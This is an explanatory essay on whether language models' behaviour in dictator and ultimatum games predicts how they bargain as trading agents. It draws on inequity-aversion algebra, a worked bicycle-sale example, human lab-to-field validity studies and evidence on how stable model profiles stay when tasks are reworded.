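# Do fairness games predict how language-model agents trade? The predictive validity of ultimatum and dictator results

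## The two games, and what it would mean for them to predict trading behaviour

The dictator game and the ultimatum game are two short experiments in which one player divides a sum of money with another. Economists have used them since the 1980s to see whether people give up money for the sake of fairness. Researchers now also run them on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and often describe a model as fair or selfish based on its answers. Firms and private users have begun to let these models trade for them. A model that does this is called an agent. It works within a scaffold of instructions, tools and memory, and acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money is at stake. We need evidence beyond the games to know whether a model that splits $100 evenly with another player will also accept a price that splits the gains evenly when it sells somebody's bicycle.

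### The rules, and how researchers draw a profile from them

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who makes no decision. In the ultimatum game, the first player, the proposer, offers a share of the sum to the second, the responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. If players cared only about money, a dictator would give nothing and a responder would accept the smallest possible amount, so a proposer would offer no more than that.

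People mostly don't play these games as purely selfish players would. In the ultimatum experiments that Fehr and Schmidt (1999) collected in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, 60 to 80 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and only 3 percent were below 20 percent. Responders often rejected low offers. The pattern held in an Indonesian experiment where the sum equalled three months' income. Dictators give less. In one study, about a fifth gave nothing, a fifth gave half, and the rest gave something in between.

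A dictator's gift is a clearer sign of generosity than a proposer's offer, because the recipient can't reject it. A proposer may offer 40 percent out of fairness, or out of fear that the responder will reject 10 percent. In Fehr and Schmidt's rough mix of responders, some accept anything and others insist on nearly half. Even a completely selfish proposer facing that mix does best to offer about a third.

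Models are easy to measure because one can ask them the same question many times. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, play the ultimatum game with pots of 2 to 10 units. They repeated each configuration 100 times, at a setting that lets the answers vary from run to run. They found the switching point, which is the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time, and used it to compute a weight for the model's aversion to getting less than the other player. They used the average offer to compute a weight for its aversion to getting more. A model's game profile consists of the average share it gives, the lowest offer it accepts and any fitted weights of this kind.

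### Inequity aversion in two lines of algebra

The weights come from Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the first player's utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Alpha is the weight on being behind and beta the weight on being ahead. Only one penalty can apply at a time. A player with a beta of 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the gift costs him one dollar but narrows the gap by two. Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is at least zero and below 1, since a player with a beta of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce his lead. They also assume beta is no larger than alpha, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

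Take a dictator with a sum of 1 who gives away a share s of no more than half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + s(2β − 1).

The dictator's choice depends on the sign of 2β − 1. If β is above 0.5, each extra cent given raises utility until the shares are equal, so the dictator gives half. Giving more would cost money and put the dictator behind. If β is below 0.5, the dictator gives nothing. Fehr and Schmidt admit that this half-or-nothing prediction is "clearly refuted by the data", since many people give 20 or 30 percent. They fix this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the lead, which produces gifts between nothing and half.

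Now take a responder who hears an offer s below half. Rejecting yields zero. Accepting yields s but leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2s, so the responder accepts when s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, that is, when

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

A responder with an alpha of zero accepts any offer. The threshold rises to 25 percent at an alpha of 0.5 and to one third at an alpha of 1, but it stays below half however large alpha grows.

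The algebra also limits what a profile can reveal. In this simple version, an even split by a dictator shows only that beta is above 0.5. An ultimatum offer is no more precise, because it depends on what the proposer expects the responder to reject. Estimating beta to three decimals therefore requires a further assumption about how offers map onto weights.

### The same agent sells a bicycle

A hypothetical agent with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.6 gives half in the dictator game and, as a responder, rejects any offer under 25 percent. These values break the rule that beta should not exceed alpha, but neither derivation above depends on that rule, and Corazzini and colleagues also report a beta higher than alpha for Gemma-7B.

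Suppose a language-model agent is selling a second-hand bicycle for a seller whose cost is 60. This is also the seller's reservation price, the lowest price worth taking. The buyer's reservation price, the most the buyer would pay, is 100. The price p divides the surplus of 40, so the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p. Suppose also that the agent knows both reservation prices and treats the seller's gain as its own payoff.

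At 80 each side gains 20. Above 80 the seller is ahead by 2p − 160, so the agent's utility is (p − 60) − 0.6(2p − 160) = 36 − 0.2p, which falls as the price rises. Below 80 the seller is behind, and utility is (p − 60) − 0.5(160 − 2p) = 2p − 140, which reaches zero at 70. So the agent likes 80 best and refuses anything under 70. This floor is the 25 percent threshold again, since a quarter of the total gain of 40 is 10, and 60 plus 10 is 70. A seller who cared only about money would hold out for 100 and, if pressed, take 61. The bicycle's owner might reasonably object that the fair-minded agent doesn't try for the last 20 and turns down a buyer who offers 68.

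The forecast of 80 is also sensitive to beta. If beta is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the agent's utility above 80 becomes 0.2p + 4, which rises with the price, so its preferred price jumps from 80 to 100. A small error in measuring beta moves the predicted price by half the surplus if the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of 0.5.

So far the agent has known what the bicycle is worth to the buyer. Real sellers seldom do. In every experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cover, all players knew how each outcome would pay everyone. Hide the buyer's value, and the agent has no way to compute an equal split, because the equal-split price is halfway between 60 and a number it cannot see. Here is how the same agent, with the same weights, would judge things for three possible buyers:

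| Buyer's value | Equal-split price | Lowest price the agent accepts | Agent's utility from selling at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 65 | 9 |
| 100 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 160 | 110 | 85 | −20 |

An offer of 75 is generous, slightly mean or insulting, depending on how much the bicycle is worth to the buyer, which the agent doesn't know. The agent can still act on a guess. If it thinks 80 and 100 are equally likely, it sells at 75, and if it thinks 100 and 160 are equally likely, it refuses. What it does then depends on the guess as much as on alpha and beta, and neither game measures how a model guesses. Buyers also have a reason to influence the guess. A buyer who persuades the agent that the bicycle is worth only 80 to him lowers the agent's preferred price from 80 to 70 without changing its preferences.

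Competition can make the weights irrelevant. Fehr and Schmidt prove that when two or more sellers with the same cost bid for one buyer, the buyer gets the whole surplus, whatever the alphas and betas. No single seller can bring about an equal outcome by holding out, so each may as well undercut. In an experiment they cite, with nine proposers competing for one responder, play reached this lopsided result after five or six rounds in each of four countries. By this logic, the agent that refuses 68 when it is the only seller would sell the bicycle for about 60 if it had a rival.

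### What "predict" means

The vocabulary for this problem comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 to specify what researchers should investigate about a psychological test before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the procedure. The investigator gives a test, independently measures some other behaviour (the criterion) in the same subjects, and computes the correlation between the two. If the criterion comes later than the test, the correlation measures predictive validity. The paper mentions an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but does care about something that the score on a block test may forecast.

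They contrast this with construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures an underlying quality such as anxiety or, here, fairness. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. A dictator game might capture a model's attitude to equality perfectly and still fail to predict sales, because sales depend on other things. It might also predict sales well for reasons unrelated to fairness.

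For a trading agent, the criterion could be the price agreed, the discount granted or the split of the surplus. Many studies report only how models split money or only how they haggle. A test of prediction needs both measurements on the same models, with the forecast fixed before anyone looks at the criterion. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this design. It fits preferences to elicitation answers alone and then uses them to forecast outcomes, though in games rather than in trading.

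Even with the pairing in place, "the profile predicts the price" can mean three different things. Two of them are that it predicts the level of behaviour and that it predicts how the models rank. If models A, B and C give 50, 40 and 30 percent in the dictator game, the same shares applied to the bicycle imply prices of 80, 84 and 88. If the three actually sell at 95, 97 and 99, the profile misses the level by 11 to 15, a large error on a surplus of 40, but ranks the models perfectly. If instead every model gives about half and sells at about 80, the profile gets the level right, but there is no ranking to predict.

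A profile might also predict how an agent responds to a change in conditions. For example, if an instruction to be tough reduces giving in the game, the same instruction might raise prices in the sale. A profile could predict this response correctly while getting both the level and the ranking wrong. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most economic experiments were only ever meant to predict the direction of an effect, not its size. In the simple framework they borrow, an outcome depends on many causes at once. For the size of one cause's effect to carry over from the laboratory, the effect must be linear and independent of all the other causes. For the direction to carry over, the cause must always push the outcome the same way, and no change in the other causes may reverse it, which is a much weaker requirement.

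Someone choosing which model should sell for them needs the ranking, someone budgeting for discounts needs the level, and someone writing the agent's instructions needs the response. Success in predicting one of these does not imply success in predicting another. Human data show a similar gap. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) found that inequity aversion predicted behaviour in the aggregate but did less well for individuals.

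### Three accounts of where the profile comes from

Whether to expect any of this to work depends on why a model splits money the way it does.

Perhaps the profile reflects a stable preference, something like an alpha and beta that stay fixed across tasks. Fehr and Schmidt make this claim about people, at least for games among anonymous strangers. Their theory predicts that behaviour will correlate across situations, and they propose estimating each person's weights in one experiment and checking them in others. They add in a footnote that a person's inequity aversion is probably different with a friend than in a business deal with a stranger. If language models have such preferences, their ranking should be the same in a sale as in a game, and so should the level, after allowing for what the agent believes about the other side. Competition could still even out the differences between models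 without refuting this account.

There is some evidence for a common source of this kind. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the dictator game to derive a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that experimenters can strengthen or weaken as the model runs. The same vector shifted behaviour in the ultimatum game, in a public-goods game (players pay into a common pot) and in a trust game (an investor sends money to a partner and hopes for a return). The effect was large in the trust game, where the average investment was 16.4 percent of the endowment without steering, 43.2 percent with positive steering and 2.8 percent with negative steering. But all of these games are stylised tasks about handing over money, and a vector that controls how strongly a model applies a sharing rule would produce the same pattern.

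The profile may reflect a norm that the game's wording evokes. "You have $100 to divide with another person" reads like a question about manners, and there is a well-known polite answer. People behave this way to some extent: Fehr and Schmidt mention that subjects contribute more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in one called the "wall street game". The same norm seems to apply when a model acts on someone's behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how appropriate various gifts are in a dictator game played this way, and an equal split scored highest, at an estimated 0.78 or so, against −0.75 for giving nothing. On this account, the level transfers only to trades that look like sharing. In a sale, the norm is different: asking for more than you expect to get is normal, and a model could follow both norms without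 contradiction. Rankings would be unreliable, since models that have all learned the same norm differ mainly in how readily a given phrase triggers it. Rewording the game without changing its rules should also change the profile.

Or perhaps a model's conduct depends on its role and instructions, and it has no bargaining character apart from them. Some early work practically assumed this. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had each model play many ultimatum responders with different surnames and titles, and its decisions varied consistently with the name and gender. Those models are long out of date, but they show how one set of weights can stand in for many participants. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) questioned how robust dictator results are for models with assigned personas, and proposed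 varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) together with neutral rewordings of the task. If the role account is right, a profile measured without instructions is of little use for predicting how an agent with instructions will behave. Models would then differ mostly in how faithfully they follow their instructions, so the most obedient model could look like the most generous seller under one set of instructions and the greediest under another.

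Two changes to the bicycle example could help to tell these accounts apart. The first keeps the figures and the model fixed, but describes the deal once as a sale and once as a gain of 40 to be shared. If the price moves a lot, that favours the norm account. The second keeps the description fixed and adds the instruction "get the best price you can for the owner". If the instruction outweighs every difference between models, that favours the role account. If the models keep their order through both changes, the stable-preference account looks better supported. The accounts are probably all partly true, in proportions that differ from model to model.

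### What deployment adds

Economists debating whether laboratory results carry over to the field tend to focus on five factors, which Kessler and Vesterlund take from Steven Levitt and John List: how closely the experimenter watches, whether subjects are anonymous, the context, the stakes, and who the subjects are. The last is less of a concern for language models, because the same model can both play the fairness games and trade, but other differences become a concern instead.

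A trading agent handles a principal's money, whereas a dictator in the game gives away its own windfall. If the agent sells the principal's bicycle for 80 instead of 100, the principal is 20 worse off. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, x is the decision-maker's own payoff, and the dictator game doesn't show whether a model trading for a principal will use the principal's gain as x or weigh the principal and the buyer as two strangers.

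Values are hidden, with the consequences worked out above.

In a trade, the other side can ask for things, whereas a dictator's recipient is silent and an ultimatum responder can only say yes or no. A customer can request a discount, plead poverty, invent a competing offer, and then ask again. An agent may give in even if its alpha and beta would otherwise have kept it at 80, because yielding to requests is a different disposition from liking equality, and a standard game profile doesn't measure how readily an agent yields.

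Trading goes on for a long time, whereas the standard games last one move. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models with human results and finds that they match in initial behaviour but not in how behaviour changes over time. In public-goods games, people typically start by contributing a fair amount and then contribute less and less. Of the eleven models with complete data, only one reduced its contributions, three ended exactly where they had started, and seven ended higher. One-shot play would not have revealed this. A shop agent that starts with sensible discounts could drift in the same unhuman way, or in another.

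Agents also use tools to look up costs, keep records and set prices, and mistakes in any of these can look like generosity. Suppose the agent misreads its records and believes the bicycle cost 50. It now thinks the surplus is 50 and its floor is 62.50, so it accepts an offer of 65 that it would have refused had it known the true cost. Anyone scoring the sale would see the seller accept an eighth of the surplus and might conclude that it no longer minded getting less than the buyer, when its alpha is still 0.5 and it accepted only because it misread the cost.

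## Evidence from people: how well the games predict behaviour outside the laboratory

Economists have tested whether fairness games predict behaviour by having people play them and then observing the same people in other settings. No comparable body of tests exists for language models, so the evidence from people is the best available guide to how well game results predict other behaviour. Most of that evidence suggests they predict it poorly, though very little of it concerns buying and selling.

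### Why people may give more in a laboratory

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) set out the case for doubt. They write a person's utility from an action as the sum of two parts:

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the action a and the stakes v. M is a moral payoff, which depends on a and v as well as n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and s, how closely other people are watching. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each player has fixed weights alpha and beta. Here, greed reduces the moral payoff more when the norm is stronger or an experimenter is watching, so someone with unchanging tastes could give half in a laboratory and nothing in a market.

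There is decent evidence that people give more when they feel watched. In one experiment cited by Levitt and List, 22 of 48 dictators gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 did when the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that other experiments cast doubt on this result. In another experiment they cite, the share of dictators who gave any money rose from 55 to 88 percent when the computer screen showed a pair of eyes.

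The standard game also restricts what people can do, since the meanest possible act is to give nothing. Dictators gave little when experimenters also let them take up to $10 from the other player. In a different experiment, most of those who shared would rather have avoided the game, and some paid to get out of it. The evidence on stakes is more mixed. Raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40 to 20 percent in one study, but raising it from $10 to $40 made no visible difference in another.

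Experimenters don't fully control the context either, because players bring some of it with them. When researchers ran a public-goods game among the Orma, players recognised it as a version of the harambee, a local collection for building a road or a school, and gave generously. The game therefore measured how the Orma behave at a harambee, which is the norm account from the previous section applied to people.

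The case closest to trading is List's work with sports-card dealers. He first had experienced dealers play a standard gift-exchange game in the laboratory. A buyer offers a price, and the seller then chooses the quality of the good, with better quality costing the seller more. Nothing obliged the sellers to reward a generous price, but they did. They did the same when List replaced the abstract good with real baseball cards, whose value depends on small flaws that an untrained buyer can't see. Then he sent confederates to buy cards on the floor of a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was studying them. There, dealers supplied high quality only when their reputation was at risk. If the buyer had no way to get a card graded, or was unlikely to come back, the quality supplied had little relationship to the price offered.

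So laboratory behaviour predicted neither how generous the dealers were at the show nor how they responded to a higher price, at least where reputation was not at stake. List's comparison doesn't show whether the dealers who were kindest in the laboratory were also the kindest at the show, because that would require matching individual scores.

### Seven games and five encounters

*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared behaviour in the games with behaviour outside the laboratory on an unusually broad scale. Earlier studies had typically paired one game with one behaviour, which makes it easy for chance correlations to be published and null results to go unreported.

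*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full design. Each of 363 people came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics (LSE) on three days of one week. On the first day they answered a questionnaire about their past good deeds. On the second they played seven games, once each: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public-goods game. On the third they did an unrelated task about consumer products, collected £30 in notes and small change, and left one at a time.

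Outside the laboratory, each person encountered one of five situations staged by the researchers. An assistant asked for help carrying two boxes to the basement (88 percent of those asked helped), asked to borrow a phone (70 percent lent one), or was collecting for a children's charity (58 percent gave), an environmental charity (33 percent) or the laboratory's own research (50 percent).

Comparing eight decisions in the games with behaviour in five situations gives forty correlations. According to LSE's summary of the published article, one of the forty was statistically significant, and none remained significant after a correction for testing so many at once. Chance alone would produce about two significant correlations. The significant one was a correlation of 0.54 between the money people sent in a trust game and what they gave to the children's charity, which the researchers attributed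 to chance.

The count makes the failure look more conclusive than it is. Only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. For half of the game decisions, only half of the players provided data, which raises the threshold to about 0.4. The study would therefore have missed most weak relationships. Still, the correlations for a single game decision switched between positive and negative across situations with no apparent pattern, which is unusual for a weak but real relationship.

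People were much more consistent within the laboratory. About two thirds of the correlations among the game decisions were significant, and some were above 0.4. In the steering experiment described earlier, one vector shifted a model's behaviour in several games at once. Such consistency across games may not extend to behaviour outside them, since these people's game decisions were correlated and still didn't predict who would carry a box.

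The published article also pools earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7 percent of the correlations between laboratory and field in that pool were significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. The share of significant correlations is well above what chance would give, so there is probably some relationship, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the person who gave more in the game would also give more outside it in between 54 and 55 percent of randomly chosen pairs. Even this may overstate the relationship, because journals prefer positive results.

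### Turning a dictator game into a street collection

Wang and Navarro-Martinez suspected that the games predict badly because they leave out features that affect behaviour outside the laboratory. They recruited 440 people and designed four dictator games, each adding one more feature of a real charity collection.

A few days after playing, participants came back for some unrelated tasks and received €15. On their way out they crossed a square where a woman with a bucket was collecting for a charity similar to the one in the games. The €15 was in coins and notes that let them give any multiple of ten cents. Some weeks later they got an email about volunteering that appeared unconnected with the experiment, and the researchers scored their interest from 0 to 4 based on what they clicked.

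| Game | What the player does | Average gift | Gave nothing | Correlation with street donation | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Splits €5 with another participant | €1.38 | 25% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Splits €5 with a charity | €2.24 | 15% | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Earns €5 in a typing task, then splits it with the charity | €1.34 | 47% | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
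| 4 | Earns €4.90, gets it in coins and meets a collector at the laboratory door | €1.21 | 40% | 0.65 | 0.03 |

(The two approximate values follow from the differences between games that the paper reports.)

Naming a charity made people more generous but did not make the game a better predictor. Those who later gave nothing on the square had given the charity €1.96 on average in game 2, where the experimenters provided the money. When people had to earn the money, nearly half gave nothing, similar to the share on the square, and the correlation rose by 0.40. Meeting a collector face to face added another 0.07, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from having people earn the money, but the researchers tested this only in a game that already named a charity, so its effect in the plain game is unknown.

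Games 1 and 3 also show that two games can have similar average gifts but differ in how well they predict behaviour. The average gift was €1.38 in game 1 and €1.34 in game 3, but game 3 is far better at predicting who will donate.

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for this kind of work. At that level, you would win the bet about 72 percent of the time. But by game 4, a woman with a bucket is asking people to give some of their wages to a similar charity, in the same words used on the square. This is close to asking people the same thing twice, so we would expect their answers to agree. The result is still informative because people knew they were in an experiment in game 4 but not on the square. Being observed evidently didn't much change how they ranked.

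The volunteering column shows that this tailoring limits what the games can predict. None of the correlations in that column is significant, and the two games that best predict donations have the correlations nearest to zero. Donations and interest in volunteering were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 across 366 people. If a general trait of generosity drove both, they should have been at least slightly correlated.

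### The case for the games

Colin Camerer disputed this pessimistic reading in *The promise and success of lab–field generalizability in experimental economics*, his 2011 review answering Levitt and List. In a working paper, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez counted seven earlier studies with significant correlations (including one by Fehr and Leibbrandt), fourteen with mixed results and five with no significant correlation. But most of these studies pair a single game with a single behaviour, and the behaviours across the literature range from catching shrimp to registering library books. Nobody knows how many failed pairings went unpublished.

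A better defence is that a single encounter is a very poor measure of a person, since somebody may refuse to carry a box because they are late for a train. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's everyday helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games correlated poorly with single acts, but predicted behaviour much better as the researchers averaged over more acts and more rounds.

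The standard formula for measurement error explains why:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the behaviour).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would turn up again if you repeated the measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that the true correlation is 0.5, that one round of a game has a reliability of 0.5, and that one day's conduct has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.16, which is close to the average in the review. Averaging seven rounds raises the reliability of the game to about 0.88, and averaging fourteen days raises that of the conduct to about 0.78. The observed correlation then rises to about 0.41, although the true correlation is still 0.5.

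This answers part of the criticism, but it can't correct a real mismatch between a game and the behaviour it is meant to predict. Games 2 and 3 differed far more in the task people did than in how many times they did it.

Defenders of the games can also argue that researchers have tested them against the wrong behaviour. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) used a language model to collect the real-world settings that researchers connect with each game in 433 economics papers. Of the ultimatum-game papers that named any setting, 35 percent named negotiations and only 4 percent named charity. For dictator-game papers, the figures were 7 and 22 percent. So few of these economists would have expected an ultimatum offer to predict whether someone lends a stranger a phone.

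This is a fair point, and it matters more for trading agents than any of the correlations, because the two large experiments measured donations and favours and involved no haggling. The ultimatum game may predict bargaining better than it predicts kindness as people leave a laboratory. Economists expect it to, but their expectation isn't evidence. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla themselves complain that, without an agreed list of behaviours the games should predict, researchers can explain away any failure and find an analogy for any success.

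Kessler and Vesterlund argue that experiments need only get the direction of an effect right. On that view, a correlation of 0.14 across individuals doesn't count against the games, because they were never meant to rank individuals. The card dealers are still a problem for this argument, because a higher price bought a better card in the laboratory but mostly didn't at the show when the dealer had no reputation to protect.

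### What carries over to language models

Some of the difficulties with human studies don't arise with language models. Levitt and List worry that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative and that traders are unusual in other ways, but these differences don't matter when the same model plays the game and trades. Asking the model repeatedly also removes most of the measurement error in the game.

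If repeating the game raises its reliability to 1 in the example above, but the criterion is still a single noisy event, the formula gives an observed correlation of only 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.22. The sales therefore need repeating as well as the games. Thousands of answers to one prompt measure responses to that prompt only, so they don't show whether a different wording would give a different profile.

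Wang and Navarro-Martinez based each correlation on around a hundred people. A researcher comparing ten language models has only ten data points, however many times each model plays. With ten points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A correlation as strong as the one in game 4 would barely reach that threshold, and one as weak as the human average would fall well short of it.

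The idea of scrutiny is harder to apply to models. A model has no reputation with the experimenter to protect, but developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, which may have a similar effect. A prompt that looks like a well-known experiment could elicit the answer that human judges tend to approve of. Researchers have to measure whether a sales conversation elicits it too.

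The result about earned money probably matters too, although it doesn't transfer directly to models. People were less generous with wages than with a windfall, but a model has neither, only a prompt that describes whose money it is. If ownership changes a person's ranking as much as it did between games 2 and 3, a profile measured with the experimenter's imaginary $100 is a doubtful guide to what the model will do with somebody's savings.

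These studies have no real counterpart to an agent's instructions. The people who walked out onto the square had played the games themselves, and nobody had told them how generous to be. An agent often does have such instructions, and its principal can rewrite them between the game and the sale. Levitt and List suspect that people with strong social preferences tend to avoid financial markets and hire agents without such preferences to trade for them. The owner of a language-model agent may not need to look for a different one, since adding a sentence to its instructions could be enough to make it tougher.

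## Repeated measurements: how stable a model's game profile is

Anyone who bases a forecast on a game profile assumes that measuring the profile again would give about the same result. When researchers ask a language model the same question a hundred times and then repeat the whole set, the two averages usually agree closely, but the model may give a quite different share if they describe the same game in different words.

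### What the average leaves out

Models are usually more generous than people. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, collected fifteen comparisons of models with human players published between 2022 and 2026. In bargaining games, the models mostly made more equal offers than people did and rejected fewer unfair ones. However, most of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and few reported effect sizes that Teo could average. In the dictator game, people give away about 28 percent. When Einwiller and colleagues tested eight somewhat newer models on it, most typically gave half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave more. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and favoured itself more often than the others did. Better reasoning may also make models less generous. In one of the studies Teo collected, Kitadai and colleagues found that the better the agents reasoned,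 the closer their ultimatum play came to the selfish solution in game theory.

Teo thinks models reproduce textbook solutions to famous games because the textbooks are in their training data. That explanation fits Kitadai's result but not the results of the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to give nothing.

The average also describes few individual models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, twelve open models proposed splits of 100 points. Their offers averaged a little over 42, close to the human average of 40, but individual models ranged from 20 to 60, and only Qwen2.5-14B matched people to within five points. None matched people in the dictator game. Knowing a model's developer doesn't help much in predicting its offer either. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, those with 4 and 14 billion parameters offered 50, while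 the one with 8 billion offered 22.

### A tolerant responder and some strict punishers

For Gemma-7B, Corazzini and colleagues estimated a beta (the weight on being ahead) of about 0.54 and an alpha (the weight on being behind) of about 0.45. They cite typical human values of 0.2 to 0.3 for beta and 0.6 to 1.0 for alpha, so Gemma reverses the usual human order. As a responder, it accepted almost any positive offer. As a proposer, it offered close to an even split, and its average offer stayed between 46 and 48 percent in every pairing when the researchers gave the players names and genders.

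Gemma's estimated alpha of 0.454 is hard to reconcile with the offers it accepted. A responder with that alpha should reject anything below about 24 percent of the pot, including offers of 1 and 2 out of 10. A responder who accepts 1 out of 10 has an alpha of at most 0.125. The small pots may explain the discrepancy. In a pot of 3, the lowest positive offer is a third of the pot, so accepting it shows only that alpha is no more than 1. An estimate that pools such pots can come out high even if the model never rejects an offer. Anyone forecasting Gemma's response to a low bid should probably use its acceptance rate rather than alpha.

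Other models have reacted to unfairness much more strongly. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 1,017 people and 4,068 participants simulated with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 watched a dictator split 30 points with someone else. Each observer had 10 points and could spend 0 to 9 of them, depending on the trial, to wipe out the dictator's earnings. People punished more as the split became more uneven, and less as the price rose. The models' punishment rate jumped between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split, then stayed roughly level up to 20:10. The models were also less sensitive to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. Overall, the odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

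Gemma and these models may treat fairness very differently, but comparing their results doesn't establish this, because the tasks also differ. A responder who rejects an offer gives up its own share, so it has a financial reason to accept unfair offers. An observer has lost nothing to the dictator and can sometimes punish at no cost to itself.

Alpha and beta also can't account for the jump at 16:14. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, each player compares the others' payoffs only with their own. Moving one point from the recipient to the dictator hardly changes how an observer with 10 points compares with them. The models behaved more as if they were following a rule to punish any unequal split. An ultimatum game wouldn't necessarily reveal such a rule, because the responder has to give up their own share to enforce it.

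Models also differ as responders in the ultimatum game. The benchmark with twelve models gave each responder a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points. Mistral-7B began accepting at 50, Qwen2.5-14B at 33 and Qwen3-14B at 25. Mistral-7B rejected an offer of 45 percent, which would require an alpha above 4.5 in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

The benchmark then changed the rules so that rejecting an offer paid 40 points. A responder who wanted the most money should then reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so reliably, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the only one trained in reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B's threshold fell from 33 to 10 when it should have risen. Three models showed no threshold under either set of rules. Their answers didn't switch from no to yes as the offers rose, so their profiles can't include a lowest acceptable offer.

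### The same game in other words

Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator task by hand and ran each ten times. They also tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed near an even split almost throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. A short system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually made little difference, but a long one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous. The researchers show most of this in plots and give few numbers, so the study is stronger evidence that wording matters than of the size of its effect.

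Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how well a model's behavior in one description of a task predicts its behavior in another. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic tasks, changing the story but never the payoffs. They mainly tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama 3.1 models. For each model, they fitted a simple regression on some of the descriptions to predict its choices from the payoffs, then applied it to a description they had held back. They compared the result with a regression fitted to the held-back description itself. If wording made no difference, the two regressions would predict the model's choices equally well.

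The discrepancy measure runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest average difference between the two regressions that any scoring rule with the same range could produce. The average was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, 0.480 for the ultimatum game and 0.525 for the dictator game. The two standard fairness games are therefore poor choices for a researcher who wants a stable measurement of a model.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the discrepancy by about an eighth across all tasks combined, but in the ultimatum game it increased the discrepancy by 0.093 on average and by 0.206 for GPT-4.1-nano. Dong and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more sensitive to how a particular description presents fairness.

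These figures are worst cases and can sound more alarming than they should. The method sorts predictions into bins, so predicted gifts of 48 and 50 percent could count as entirely different, although the difference wouldn't matter to a seller. When the researchers added the description as another predictor, the share of variation they could explain rose by an average of only 7.6 percentage points, or 3.4 with step-by-step reasoning. But that average covers the stable tasks as well as the unstable ones, and the size of the pot presumably explains much of the variation in how much money a model gives. Neither number measures how many percentage points a typical rewording adds to a gift or takes away.

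Some models have played consistently when their instructions were reworded. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports that when Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote GPT-4o's instructions for ultimatum bargaining, the acceptance rate and the number of turns barely changed. This test was a small pilot in which the proposer was always told to be greedy, and such a blunt instruction may make the rest of the wording matter little.

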